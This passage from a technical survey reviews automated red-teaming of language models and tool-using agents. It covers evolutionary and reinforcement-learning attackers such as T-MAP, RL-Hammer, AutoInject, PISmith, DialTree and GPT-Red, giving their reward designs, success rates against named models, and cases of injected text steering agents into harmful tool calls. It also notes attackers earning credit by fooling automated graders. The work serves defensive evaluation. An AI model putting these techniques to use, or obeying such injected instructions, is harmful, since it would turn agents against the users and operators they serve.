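3. A mutator model rewrites the target cell's prompt, using both diagnoses and a record of earlier tool calls.
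4. The agent runs on the new prompt, and a judge grades the trajectory on the four levels from refusal to fully realised harm.
5. The new prompt replaces the old one if its level is higher. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two trajectories.
6. Another model adds the new tool calls to the record.

In standard evolution, the mutator rewrites the parent's text to suit a new cell. T-MAP's mutator receives only a short description of why the parent worked, so it can apply that lesson in a new cell without copying the parent's wording. This probably explains why T-MAP's stored prompts overlapped less in wording (0.25) than those from standard evolution (0.45).

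The record of tool calls is a directed graph. Each tool is a node, and an arrow from one tool to another means that an agent called the second immediately after the first. Each arrow is labeled with how often that step succeeded and failed, and why. In the Slack environment, for example, the strongest arrows ran from listing channels to searching messages to posting. The mutator can use the graph to favor sequences that have worked and avoid those that tend to cause errors.

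A step counts as a success in the graph if the tool did what the agent intended, whether or not the result was harmful. The graph therefore mostly records how the tools work. An outside attacker would have to learn this by trial and error, but developers testing their own agent could supply much of it in advance.

### Comparing five methods at the same number of runs

In the main experiment, repeated sampling, linear refinement, standard evolution and T-MAP each used 300 prompts per environment. The agent, based on GPT-5-mini, worked through five servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The servers let it run code, use Slack and Gmail, control a web browser (Playwright) and manage files. The table shows the percentage of cells whose final prompt led to fully realised harm. The last column shows the average from a repeat of the experiment with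 three random seeds.

| Method | Code | Slack | Gmail | Browser | Files | Average | Three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Repeated sampling | 1.6 | 10.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Linear refinement | 3.1 | 10.9 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 40.6 | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| Standard evolution | 48.4 | 28.1 | 10.9 | 3.1 | 71.9 | 32.5 | 22.4 |
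| T-MAP | 56.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 | 37.5 | 84.4 | 57.8 | 54.8 |

T-MAP still leads in the repeated runs, but standard evolution looks much weaker. Its average falls by ten points, and its results in the file environment have a standard deviation of 16 points. Its advantage over linear refinement shrinks from 17 points in the main experiment to about eight.

Sharing prompts between cells helped most when the main obstacle was refusal. In the code environment, the agent refused 70.3% of the final prompts from linear refinement but only 17.2% of those from standard evolution. In the browser environment, standard evolution reduced refusals from 76.6% to 40.6%, but only 3.1% of its prompts succeeded, because when the agent didn't refuse, it usually made errors or stopped partway. T-MAP raised the success rate there to 37.5%, which suggests that feedback on tool calls matters most once the agent is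 willing to start.

Standard evolution and T-MAP keep the same kind of grid, so the 25-point difference in their averages comes mainly from the information the mutator receives. This fits the doubt Nasr and colleagues expressed about evolutionary algorithms. The way a program stores its candidates may matter less than the information it gives the model that rewrites them.

The methods had equal numbers of target runs, but T-MAP makes more model calls between runs. Each new prompt requires five calls, for two diagnoses, a rewrite, a grade and an update of the graph, plus a sixth for a comparison if the grades are tied. Repeated sampling needs about two, one to write the prompt and one to grade the result.

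Based on the reported token counts and prices, the attacker's calls account for an estimated 27% to 41% of T-MAP's total cost, depending on the environment. Even if repeated sampling spent nothing on writing and judging, the same money would buy at most 1.7 times as many target runs. If attempts were independent, this would raise repeated sampling's 10.0% to about 16%. The extra calls therefore can't explain the gap between repeated sampling and T-MAP.

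Standard evolution is harder to adjust for because its later attempts build on earlier ones. But it had levelled off by the end of the search, so more runs might not have helped much. The attacker's extra calls would matter even less with an expensive target such as Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $20.51 to run for one search.

### What the diagnoses and the graph add

A second experiment removed T-MAP's two sources of feedback in turn, averaging over the same five environments:

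| Version | Fully realised | Refused | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full T-MAP | 58.4% | 11.9% | 23.9 |
| No tool graph | 45.7% | 13.1% | 21.4 |
| No diagnosis | 49.8% | 15.6% | 21.1 |

Without the graph, tool errors nearly doubled, from 11.0% to 20.1% of prompts, while refusals hardly changed. Without the diagnoses, refusals rose more. The two kinds of feedback seem to help at different stages of an attack. The variation between seeds suggests that the five-environment average for full T-MAP has a standard deviation of only about two points, so both losses are probably real.

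No version of T-MAP kept the graph but removed the archive. Testing repeated sampling with access to the graph would show how much of T-MAP's success comes from evolution and how much comes from knowing which tool calls work.

In the main comparison, T-MAP found an average of 21.8 distinct successful tool sequences per environment, compared with 12.8 for standard evolution, 9.2 for linear refinement and 6.0 for repeated sampling. Most of this increase comes from T-MAP having more successes. It had about 37 successful cells per environment and standard evolution had about 21, so both found roughly 0.6 distinct sequences per successful cell. The count treats two sequences as different even if the only difference is one extra call.

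Attacks that span several servers are closer to the multi-step exploits that worry developers. *T-MAP* tests three server combinations: Slack with code execution, the browser with files, and Gmail with both code and files. Success rates were generally lower than with a single server, though T-MAP still had the highest. Of the distinct tool sequences it produced, 46.3% crossed from one server to another, compared with 14% to 23% for the other methods.

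These chains are fairly short because the mutator is instructed to write simple plans of one to four steps. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about exploits that need ten or twenty calls in the right order.

### Evolving the attacker

An evolutionary search can also modify the program that writes the attacks. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) evolves complete programs for single-turn attacks on chat models. GPT-5 reads an archive of earlier programs and their success rates, then writes several new ones. The system tests the new programs on a small set of harmful requests, repairs any that crash, evaluates the best one more fully and adds it to the archive. Later programs can also look up which prompts failed before.

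On HarmBench, the best programs succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 2 7B, 98% against Llama 3 8B and 100% against Qwen3-8B. Evolving them took at most six, four and two generations, respectively. Programs designed for the small open models also worked without changes on other models, succeeding on 100% of requests against GPT-5.1, 88% against GPT-5.2 and 48% against Claude Haiku 4.5. These are not single-attempt rates, because a program may query the target several times before it returns its final prompt.

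The starting archive contained only two programs. One, a human design that used the judge's confidence to rank and refine its reasoning, succeeded on about 50% of requests against Llama 2 7B by itself. Evolution improved on this program, but when Yuan and colleagues removed it and ran the search again, the results stopped improving after the second generation. The search also fell short of its best results when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer.

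The designs also became repetitive. In ten generations against Llama 2 7B, the designer used attack templates and genetic operators ten times each, and methods for suppressing refusals eight times. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the designer's training on published red teaming research. The designer's range was narrow from the start, before selection could reduce diversity, and an archive can preserve only designs that have been proposed.

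*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves a single written document, called a skill, that guides an attacker of tool-using agents on which jailbreak tools to prefer and when to switch. The attacker, GPT-4o mini, can choose among seven tools, six of them from earlier work, and has up to 20 steps for each case. The targets run in Claude Code and Codex, two commercial systems that let a model edit files and run commands.

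The system first measures each tool by itself on a set of training cases. It then runs the attacker, collects its trajectories and credits each success to the last tool used before it. Without this rule, a tool that the attacker uses often would appear in many successful trajectories and get credit for successes it didn't produce. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8 in most of the experiments, reads the trajectories in small batches and edits the skill. The system keeps the new version only if it scores higher on a separate set of validation cases. Because there is only one document and no crossover, this is linear refinement of the attacker's instructions.

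On Agent Security Bench, where an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, the skill raised success against MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code from 77.5% to 93.2% and reduced the average number of jailbreak tool calls from 3.0 to 1.8. But FlipAttack, one of the seven tools, reached 91.8% by itself, so much of what the attacker learned from the skill was evidently to use FlipAttack early. The skill contributed more in Codex, where success was 92.8% with the skill and 81.1% with FlipAttack alone. The unmodified requests already succeeded 72.5% of the time in Claude Code and 63.2% in Codex, which limits how much any attack can raise the success rate on this benchmark.

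AgentHarm was harder for the attacker. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, the average harm score rose from 34.3% without a skill to 74.3% with one, while FlipAttack alone scored 67.9%. The skill also transferred between systems. When Zhang and colleagues took a version developed against MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code and used it in Codex, it reached 90.5% on Agent Security Bench, close to the 92.8% reached by a skill developed in Codex.

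The validation check failed in one case. Against MiniMax-M2.5 on AgentHarm, the fourth revision raised the validation score from 18.5% to 28.1%, so the system accepted it, but the score on the test cases fell from 28.8% to 20.8%. The new version had replaced advice to try many different tools with advice to use two repeatedly. The validation set contained only 20 cases, so full success on two more could raise the score by ten points.

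## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning stores what it has learned in the parameters of the model that writes the attacks, whereas a tree or archive search stores it as a list of earlier attacks. After each batch of runs against the target, an update makes the model more likely to write attacks like those that earned a high reward. Most of these runs happen during training. Afterwards, the attacker can write an attack for a new goal without testing anything first.

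Whether training an attacker saves target runs depends on the number of goals. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) trains a prompt injection attacker, RL-Hammer, on 310 attack goals. The attacker writes eight attacks for each goal and goes through the goals 40 times, so the target has to process 99,200 attacks. CONTRA, the search over an agent's configuration files, stops at 125 configurations per goal. If a trained attacker then needed only one run per goal, training on RL-Hammer's scale would break even after 800 goals with a search that used all 125 configurations. Training would therefore save runs for a developer who tests every new version of an agent on thousands of tasks, but not for someone with a single goal. The calculation also assumes that the trained attacker works on new goals, and ideally it would work on new models too.

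### The objective and the group comparison

Let $\pi$ be the attacker, $g$ the attack goal, $x$ an attack and $R$ its reward. Training usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi(\cdot\mid g)}\big[R(x,g)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a copy of the attacker from before this training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over attacks the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each attack's probability under the trained model and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. An attack that is 100 times as probable as it was under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ contributes $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, so with $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty subtracts 0.046 from its reward. The penalty discourages the attacker from producing gibberish,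 but it also limits how far the attacker can specialise.

Most recent attackers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each goal, the attacker writes a group of $K$ attacks and compares their rewards with one another. The advantage of attack $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

Updates make attacks with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If $\rho_i$ is the attack's probability under the updated attacker divided by its probability before the update, GRPO maximises

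$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The clipping limits how much one lucky group can change the attacker. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once an update makes a successful attack 1.2 times as probable. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves computation.

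Suppose one attack in a group of 16 succeeds and earns a reward of 1, and the other 15 earn 0. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation 0.242, so the success has an advantage of 3.87 and each failure has an advantage of −0.26. If all 16 attacks fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

### When almost every attempt fails

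Well-defended targets make all-failure groups the normal case. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the share of groups without a success is $(1-p)^K$. For groups of 16:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with no success | Target runs per group with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 20 |
| 1% | 85% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 1,008 |

Repeated sampling also takes longer on a harder target, but it needs only one success per goal, while a trained attacker needs many because each update changes it only slightly. This need limited the attacker that Wen and colleagues trained with plain GRPO. It reached about 60% success against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed near zero against commercial models and models with built-in defences, even after long training.

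Researchers have tried four main remedies: adding an easier target, giving partial credit to failed attacks, rewarding the attacker for continuing to explore, and having it try to improve on its best attack so far. Each gives the attacker information beyond whether an attack succeeded against the original target, and that information can mislead it.

### RL-Hammer: learning from an easier target

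Wen and colleagues first trained the attacker on an easy model and then moved it to a hard one. By then it had specialised in the easy model, and its attacks failed on the hard one. Midway through training on the easy model, however, it had occasionally produced attacks that worked on both, so the team switched to training on both models from the start. An attack earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds on both models, $\alpha$ if only on the hard one, and $1-\alpha$ if only on the easy one.

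If 30% of attacks work on the easy model, more than 99% of groups of 16 attacks contain at least one success, so the attacker nearly always has something to learn from. The method depends on the two models sharing weaknesses. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a reward that gave partial credit for breaking one model worked much better than a reward given only for breaking both.

They also removed the KL penalty, because even $\beta = 0.01$ clearly lowered the attacker's rewards. Without the penalty, some attacks became extremely long and repetitive, so an attack now had to appear between two fixed markers to receive any reward. Adding a separate reward for correct markers led the attacker to learn the formatting and neglect the attack.

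The main tests used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only two tools, the one that the user's task requires and the one that the attacker wants it to call. Code checks whether the agent makes the attacker's call with the right inputs. The table shows success on 100 held-out goals. Every attacker trained on Llama-3.1-8B as the easy target, and the left column gives the hard target, if any:

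| Hard target in training | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

An attacker trained on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 succeeded on 72% of goals against GPT-5. Training therefore works well against the models the attacker trained on, but results on other models vary widely. Transfer was most reliable within a model family. An attacker trained on Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to resist injections, had a 99% success rate against the 70-billion-parameter version but only 11% against GPT-4o.

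InjecAgent tests a single decision, so these figures don't measure success at multi-step exploits. On AgentDojo, where the agent has all the tools of a simulated workplace, RL-Hammer succeeded on 51% of test cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best handwritten template reached 21% and 12%. When Wen and colleagues presented the attacker's instructions as the user's own request, GPT-4o completed only 63% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%. Most of the attacks that failed on GPT-4o may therefore have failed because the agent couldn't complete the task.

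### AutoInject: a fresh attacker for every goal

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses GRPO almost as a search method. Its system, AutoInject, starts again from the same 1.5-billion-parameter language model for each combination of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo. The model writes suffixes, which the program adds to a plain statement of the attacker's instruction. Training stops once an attack achieves the goal while the agent also completes the user's task, or after 260 target runs. The updated parameters retain what has worked on this one case, so training must be repeated for every new goal.

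To distinguish between failures, AutoInject keeps the best suffix so far, $x^*$, and has GPT-4o-mini compare each new suffix with it. The reward is

$$R = \alpha\, r^{\mathrm{sec}} + \beta\, r^{\mathrm{util}} + \gamma\, P(x \succ x^*)$$

where $r^{\mathrm{sec}}$ records whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, $r^{\mathrm{util}}$ whether it finished the user's task, and the last term is the probability GPT-4o-mini assigns to the new suffix being the better one. The weight $\gamma$ changes during training, so that the comparison matters most early on. GPT-4o-mini receives the goal, the context and the two suffixes, but not the agent's behaviour. Its preference is an informed guess about which text looks more persuasive, and it doesn't measure how close the agent came to complying.

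*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a simpler way to reuse the best attack. After the first attempt at each training example, the attacker's prompt includes the best suffix found for that example, and the attacker tries to beat it.

On AgentDojo, AutoInject did much better than the handwritten templates:

| Model behind the agent | Best template | AutoInject |
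|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

A template gets one attempt per case, though, and AutoInject gets up to 260. A fairer comparison comes from an experiment on the banking tasks, in which Chen and colleagues removed the parameter updates, the comparison reward, or both. With both removed, the small model simply writes suffixes and the program keeps the best, which is repeated sampling:

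| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| No comparison reward | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| No parameter updates | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Repeated sampling does nearly as well as the full system against the easy target, but training doubles the success rate against GPT-5-nano. The comparison reward adds only two points without training but nearly twelve with it, as one would expect if its main use is to give GRPO a training signal when every attack in a group fails. Banking tasks are unusually easy to attack, since the full system's success rate on GPT-5-nano across all of AgentDojo is only 11.5%.

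The same experiment also casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' claim that training on $r^{\mathrm{util}}$ explains why agents often did better at the user's task when attacked. With three of the four models, agents under attack by AutoInject completed the task more often than agents left alone (90% against 80% for GPT-5-nano), and with Gemini 2.5 Flash less often (42% against 48%). But on the banking tasks the agent completed 87.5% both with the full system and with plain sampling, so choosing the best of many runs probably explains the improvement for GPT-5-nano.

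The AutoInject paper also compares its method with its own version of the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues, using the same models and budget. The two performed about equally against small open models (42.5% and 40% on one, 35% each on another). On the GPT-5-nano banking tasks, evolution reached 13.9%, less than repeated sampling. Nasr and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite attacks, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters may not be able to learn much from reading earlier results, an ability that updating its parameters doesn't require. The experiment suggests that training helps a weak attacker more than a written history does, but it doesn't show which works better for a strong one.

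AutoInject succeeded in 21.9% of cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B on a set of the hardest AgentDojo tasks, compared with 3.1% for the best template. Those percentages match 7 and 1 successes out of 32 cases, so the exact gap is uncertain.

To model an attacker who can't query the real target, Chen and colleagues optimised suffixes on GPT-5-nano and tested them on other models. When the attacker's goal stayed fixed and the user's task varied, the suffixes succeeded in 45% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, but in less than 8% against GPT-4.1-nano and two Gemini models. They also trained RL-Hammer on GPT-5-nano, and it succeeded in 23% of cases against GPT-4o-mini and less than 5% against the others. But they gave it only 3,900 queries, compared with 99,200 in its original InjecAgent training.

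In a second test, on eight combinations from all four AgentDojo environments, the suffixes had a 56% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task only 7% of the time, compared with 50% without an attack, so a user would probably notice something was wrong.

### PISmith: why standard GRPO stalls

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept the target's yes-or-no result as the only reward but changed how the attacker learns from it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B and identified two reasons why standard GRPO gets stuck.

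The attacker can stop exploring too soon because training reinforces whatever wording happened to produce its few early successes. This lowers its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices over possible next words, and the attacks in each group become nearly identical. They tend to fail together, which leaves every advantage at zero, so the attacker can't learn to try different ones.

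The attacker also learns too little when it does succeed. In the group of 16 described earlier, the 15 failures have a combined advantage of −3.87, which cancels the success's +3.87. Yin and colleagues argue that the success should count for more because it reveals an actual weakness, while each failure only rules out one wording.

PISmith therefore drops the KL penalty and rewards entropy instead, but only when entropy falls below a set level. A constant reward for randomness would eventually produce word salad. The reward is largest when the average success rate $\bar r$ is low. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of each success by

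$$1 + (\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau} \qquad \text{when } \bar r < \tau$$

and by 1 otherwise. With $\gamma_{\max} = 5$, a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5 and one success in 16, the multiplier is 4.5, which raises that success's advantage from 3.87 to about 17.

Yin and colleagues trained on 100 question-answering examples and tested on 13 datasets in which the target reads a document containing an injection but uses no tools. These are average success rates for a single attempt:

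| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 5% |
| PISmith without the entropy reward | 9% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |
| PISmith without the larger weight for successes | 57% |
| PISmith | 87% |

Exploration was evidently the tighter bottleneck. Giving more weight to successes does little for an attacker that has stopped finding any.

On InjecAgent, PISmith and RL-Hammer were nearly level. They succeeded on 99% and 98% of single attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B, and on 95% and 86% against GPT-5-nano. Standard GRPO reached 61% against GPT-4.1-nano, so it doesn't stall on every commercial model. For AgentDojo, Yin and colleagues trained on the office tasks and tested on the whole benchmark, which includes those tasks:

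| Model behind the agent | Best template | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20% | 64% | 81% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 24% | 38% |

They compared PISmith only with templates here, so its advantage over RL-Hammer on longer agent tasks remains untested.

More varied training data made PISmith more effective against GPT-5-nano. Adding coding tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, raised its success rate on AgentDojo to 52% with one attempt and 75% with ten. AutoInject reached 11.5% against the same model with up to 260 attempts per case. PISmith's attacker is larger and the set-ups differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that attackers benefit from applying what they learn on one task to the next.

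### DialTree: growing trees during training

An attacker that plants text in an email acts once, but an attacker in a conversation acts at every turn, so training has to determine which turn affected the outcome. DialTree, the system in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, addresses this problem for chat models by drawing GRPO's groups from a tree of conversations.

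The attacker, Llama-3.1-8B, first trains on 397 example attack conversations, which teach it to write private reasoning and then a message at each turn. It then trains by reinforcement learning on 500 harmful goals, with the very small Llama-3.2-1B as the target. At each turn, the attacker writes four alternative messages for each surviving conversation, and the target answers each one. A classifier ends any branch in which the target has given a harmful answer. After five turns, each complete conversation gets a reward of 1 if it contains a harmful answer and 0 if not, and GRPO compares conversations with the same goal.

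Suppose two conversations share their first two turns, then diverge, and only one succeeds. GRPO raises the probability of everything in the successful conversation and lowers it for everything in the other. These effects largely cancel on the shared turns, leaving a training signal about the message where the conversations diverged. Two unrelated conversations would not isolate that message. Sharing turns also reduces the number of replies needed. A full tree with two branches per turn yields 32 five-turn conversations from 62 replies, while 32 separate conversations would take 160.

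DialTree prunes messages that lack the required reasoning or question, and conversations that have strayed from the goal. If too many branches are left, it keeps a random selection, whereas beam search would keep the highest scorers. A conversation that starts innocently therefore has the same chance of being kept as one that already looks harmful.

Training at first made the attacker lose the ability to produce the required format. About 60% of conversations failed early in training, and each update made every token in a failed conversation less probable, including the markers that separate reasoning from message. Within 40 training steps, almost every conversation contained an invalid turn and rewards fell to nearly zero. DialTree therefore leaves the markers out of the update when a conversation has a negative advantage, but still reinforces them when the advantage is positive. This kept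 the share of malformed conversations below 50% for most of training. Excluding the markers from all updates only delayed the collapse to about step 60.

At test time, DialTree's trained attacker holds a single conversation of up to five turns, without using a tree. An attack succeeds only if a held-out judge, GPT-4o, gives the answer the highest harm rating. On 200 HarmBench requests, DialTree's success rate averaged 81.5% across 12 chat models, compared with 37.3% for X-Teaming, the next best method. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, DialTree reached 71%, and no other method exceeded 26%. DialTree also sent the fewest queries per target model, though this count excludes its training queries.

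A smaller set of experiments, with two branches per turn and 200 training goals, measured the tree's contribution. Training on trees raised the success rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points over GRPO on separate conversations with the same format and topic filters. Removing all pruning from tree training lowered the average success rate over three targets from 76% to 51%. Training on separate conversations with the filters therefore beat training on unpruned trees by about 15 points. Some of the tree's contribution may come from greater variety, since branching sharply reduced the overlap in wording among training conversations.

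DialTree's attacks on a one-billion-parameter model also worked on some of the best chat models of 2025, whereas RL-Hammer's attacks on an easy target failed on GPT-4o. A conversational attacker can change its approach after each refusal, which may be why it transfers better than fixed planted text. The tasks also differ, because an injection has to produce one exact tool call, while many answers count as harmful on HarmBench.

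### Learning the value of a turn

DialTree still rewards the conversation as a whole, so a wasted turn in a successful conversation gets credit. Belaire and colleagues instead train a network, called a critic, to estimate how promising each decision is. Their attacker, which also targets chat models, has two levels. At each turn, the upper level chooses a guide, such as a persona or a line of questioning, and the lower level writes the message one token at a time. Only the upper level receives the harmful goal.

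For a conversation $s$ and a guide $z$, the upper critic learns

$$Q(s,z) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(v) - R(u) + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $u$ is the attacker's message, $v$ the target's reply, $R$ the harm score that a safety classifier gives to each, and $V(s')$ the estimated value of the conversation after the reply. Subtracting $R(u)$ favours messages that look harmless themselves, and the discounted last term gives credit to an innocent opening that tends to lead somewhere.

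The program assigns credit to the lower level token by token. It hides one or two tokens of the message and measures how far the score drops, without running the target again. The drop reflects how much those tokens affected the classifier's rating of the exchange, which may differ from how much they affected the target.

With five turns and a target that received the whole conversation, the attacker succeeded on 62.5% of HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B and 41% against GPT-5.4-mini. The best rival methods reached 41% and 20%. Several rivals had much higher success rates when the target received only the latest message. WildTeaming's rate on Llama fell from 65% to 10% when the target also received the history.

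Belaire and colleagues then tested how much each level of the hierarchy contributed on Llama, with a target that saw only the latest message. The full system had a success rate of 75.2%, which fell to 47.0% when the upper level was untrained, 40.7% when the lower level was untrained, and 31.2% when the upper level was removed. Choosing a direction and writing a good message evidently both have to be learned.

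These results can't be ranked against DialTree's, because the judges, conversation lengths and training data differ and neither paper tests the other's method. Belaire and colleagues say that no one has yet developed a hierarchical attacker for agentic tasks. Such an attacker would suit a malicious user who can reply to an agent repeatedly better than an outsider who plants text once.

### Collapse onto a few attacks

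Trained attackers tend to repeat themselves, as the DeepMind question-writer from 2022 did with the word "invisible". RL-Hammer usually settles on one set of sentences and puts it around every goal. Wen and colleagues point out that the pattern is so regular that a person could paste in the sentences by hand, without the attacker. In AutoInject, one odd string of tokens recurred across suffixes and worked on up to 70 combinations of user task and goal against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues connect this string to the examples in the attacker's prompt.

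The objective itself encourages this repetition. Suppose one attack works on 60% of goals and another works on exactly the remaining 40%, and the attacker can't tell in advance which goal needs which. Always using the first attack earns an average reward of 0.6, while choosing between them at random earns 0.5, so training favours the first. But with ten attempts per goal, choosing at random would succeed on 99.9% of goals, while always using the first attack would still succeed on only 60%. Training for the best single attempt can therefore make an attacker worse at finding the full range of vulnerabilities.

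If PISmith had the same 24% chance of success on every attempt at every AgentDojo case against GPT-5-nano, ten attempts would succeed on 94% of cases. The actual figure was 38%. Differences in difficulty between cases explain part of the gap, and repeated use of similar attacks may explain some of the rest. An entropy reward preserves variety in wording, but not necessarily in strategy.

Wen and colleagues rewarded variety directly, using four measures of similarity. Each measure improved when they trained on it, with the overlap in wording falling from 0.56 to 0.02, and attacks still succeeded at least 97% of the time. But when the researchers read the attacks, they found that the strategy was still the same. An attacker rewarded for different wording had changed capitalization and swapped phrases, and one rewarded for different meaning had put an irrelevant question before the usual text.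 Training again from a different random seed sometimes produced a new strategy, so several separately trained attackers may find more strategies than one attacker with a diversity reward.

Belaire and colleagues had more success by building variety into the attacker's decisions. Their score for the difference in meaning between attacks was 0.92 with the upper level and 0.55 without it, although they never rewarded diversity. The attacker chooses a guide, such as a persona or line of questioning, before it writes, so changing the guide changes more than the phrasing. But this score was also computed from embeddings, and irrelevant additions had raised a similar measure for RL-Hammer.

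### GPT-Red: many defenders and a search of its own

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published training run of this kind. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, may change one tool result or a few unprotected files that an agent reads. It receives a reward if the agent then carries out the attacker's goal, and nothing if the attack breaks the rules. OpenAI trains the defending models at the same time and rewards them for resisting attacks while completing their own tasks.

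In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Keeping the defender fixed during training made collapse more likely and produced attacks that worked worse on other models. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In one trial with nine fixed defenders, attacks that succeeded on one model often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness. Varied attacks earn more reward in this setup, so the attacker gains nothing by faking variety.

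GPT-Red also searches at attack time. During both training and use, it can send draft attacks to the defender, read the results, and revise the drafts before submitting a final version. Only the final version counts for the reward. The training doesn't prescribe any search procedures, and GPT-Red developed some of its own. To extract a secret PIN from a chat model, for example, it repeatedly divided the possible numbers into groups and worked out which group contained the right one.

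Wallace and colleagues measured the value of this feedback separately from that of training. On chat tasks where a user's message conflicts with higher-priority instructions, an untrained attacker that revised its drafts in sequence beat the same attacker making independent attempts, given the same number of queries. Training helped further on hard tasks. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 each attacked a command-line coding agent, using the same tools, on ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

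The group also tried GPT-Red on an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent answered customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation first. It then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

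## How judges and rewards shape what is found

Some attack outcomes are easy to check, such as whether a vending machine's price has dropped to 50 cents, but many harmful ones are harder to verify. The judge has to estimate those, and the search keeps whatever the judge scores highly. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that when automated graders supply both the reward and the evaluation, an attacker can get credit for fooling the grader without successfully attacking the model.

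### Five kinds of signal

| Signal | What it detects | What it misses | What a search guided by it tends to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the environment's final state | Whether a specified action took place | Near misses, and harm that nobody wrote a check for | Real but narrow successes, or nothing on a hard target |
| Classifier | Text similar to its harmful training examples | Whether any tool did anything | Text just past the classifier's threshold |
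| Language model's graded score | Partial progress and context | Details buried in long records | Runs that look advanced |
| Judge's token probability | Small differences between failures | Whatever the judge misunderstands | Runs that make the judge more confident |
| Bonus for new tasks | Whether an attack adds to earlier ones | How reliable the attack is | A broader collection, including flukes |

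*David vs. Goliath* (2026) trains an attacker that talks to a tool-using agent, and uses code to check whether each attack succeeded. The agent must have called the specified tools with the correct arguments or leaked a secret string, so persuasive wording alone doesn't count as success. But against a robust target, the attacker may never pass the check. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that this lack of successes prevents even PISmith from training an effective attacker.

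A state check also doesn't show that a real outsider could have carried out the attack, because an attacker in training might succeed by changing something that no outsider controls. Wallace and colleagues therefore use code and language models to reject invalid attacks. In some tasks, the planted text must match the format of a real tool response or stay under a length limit.

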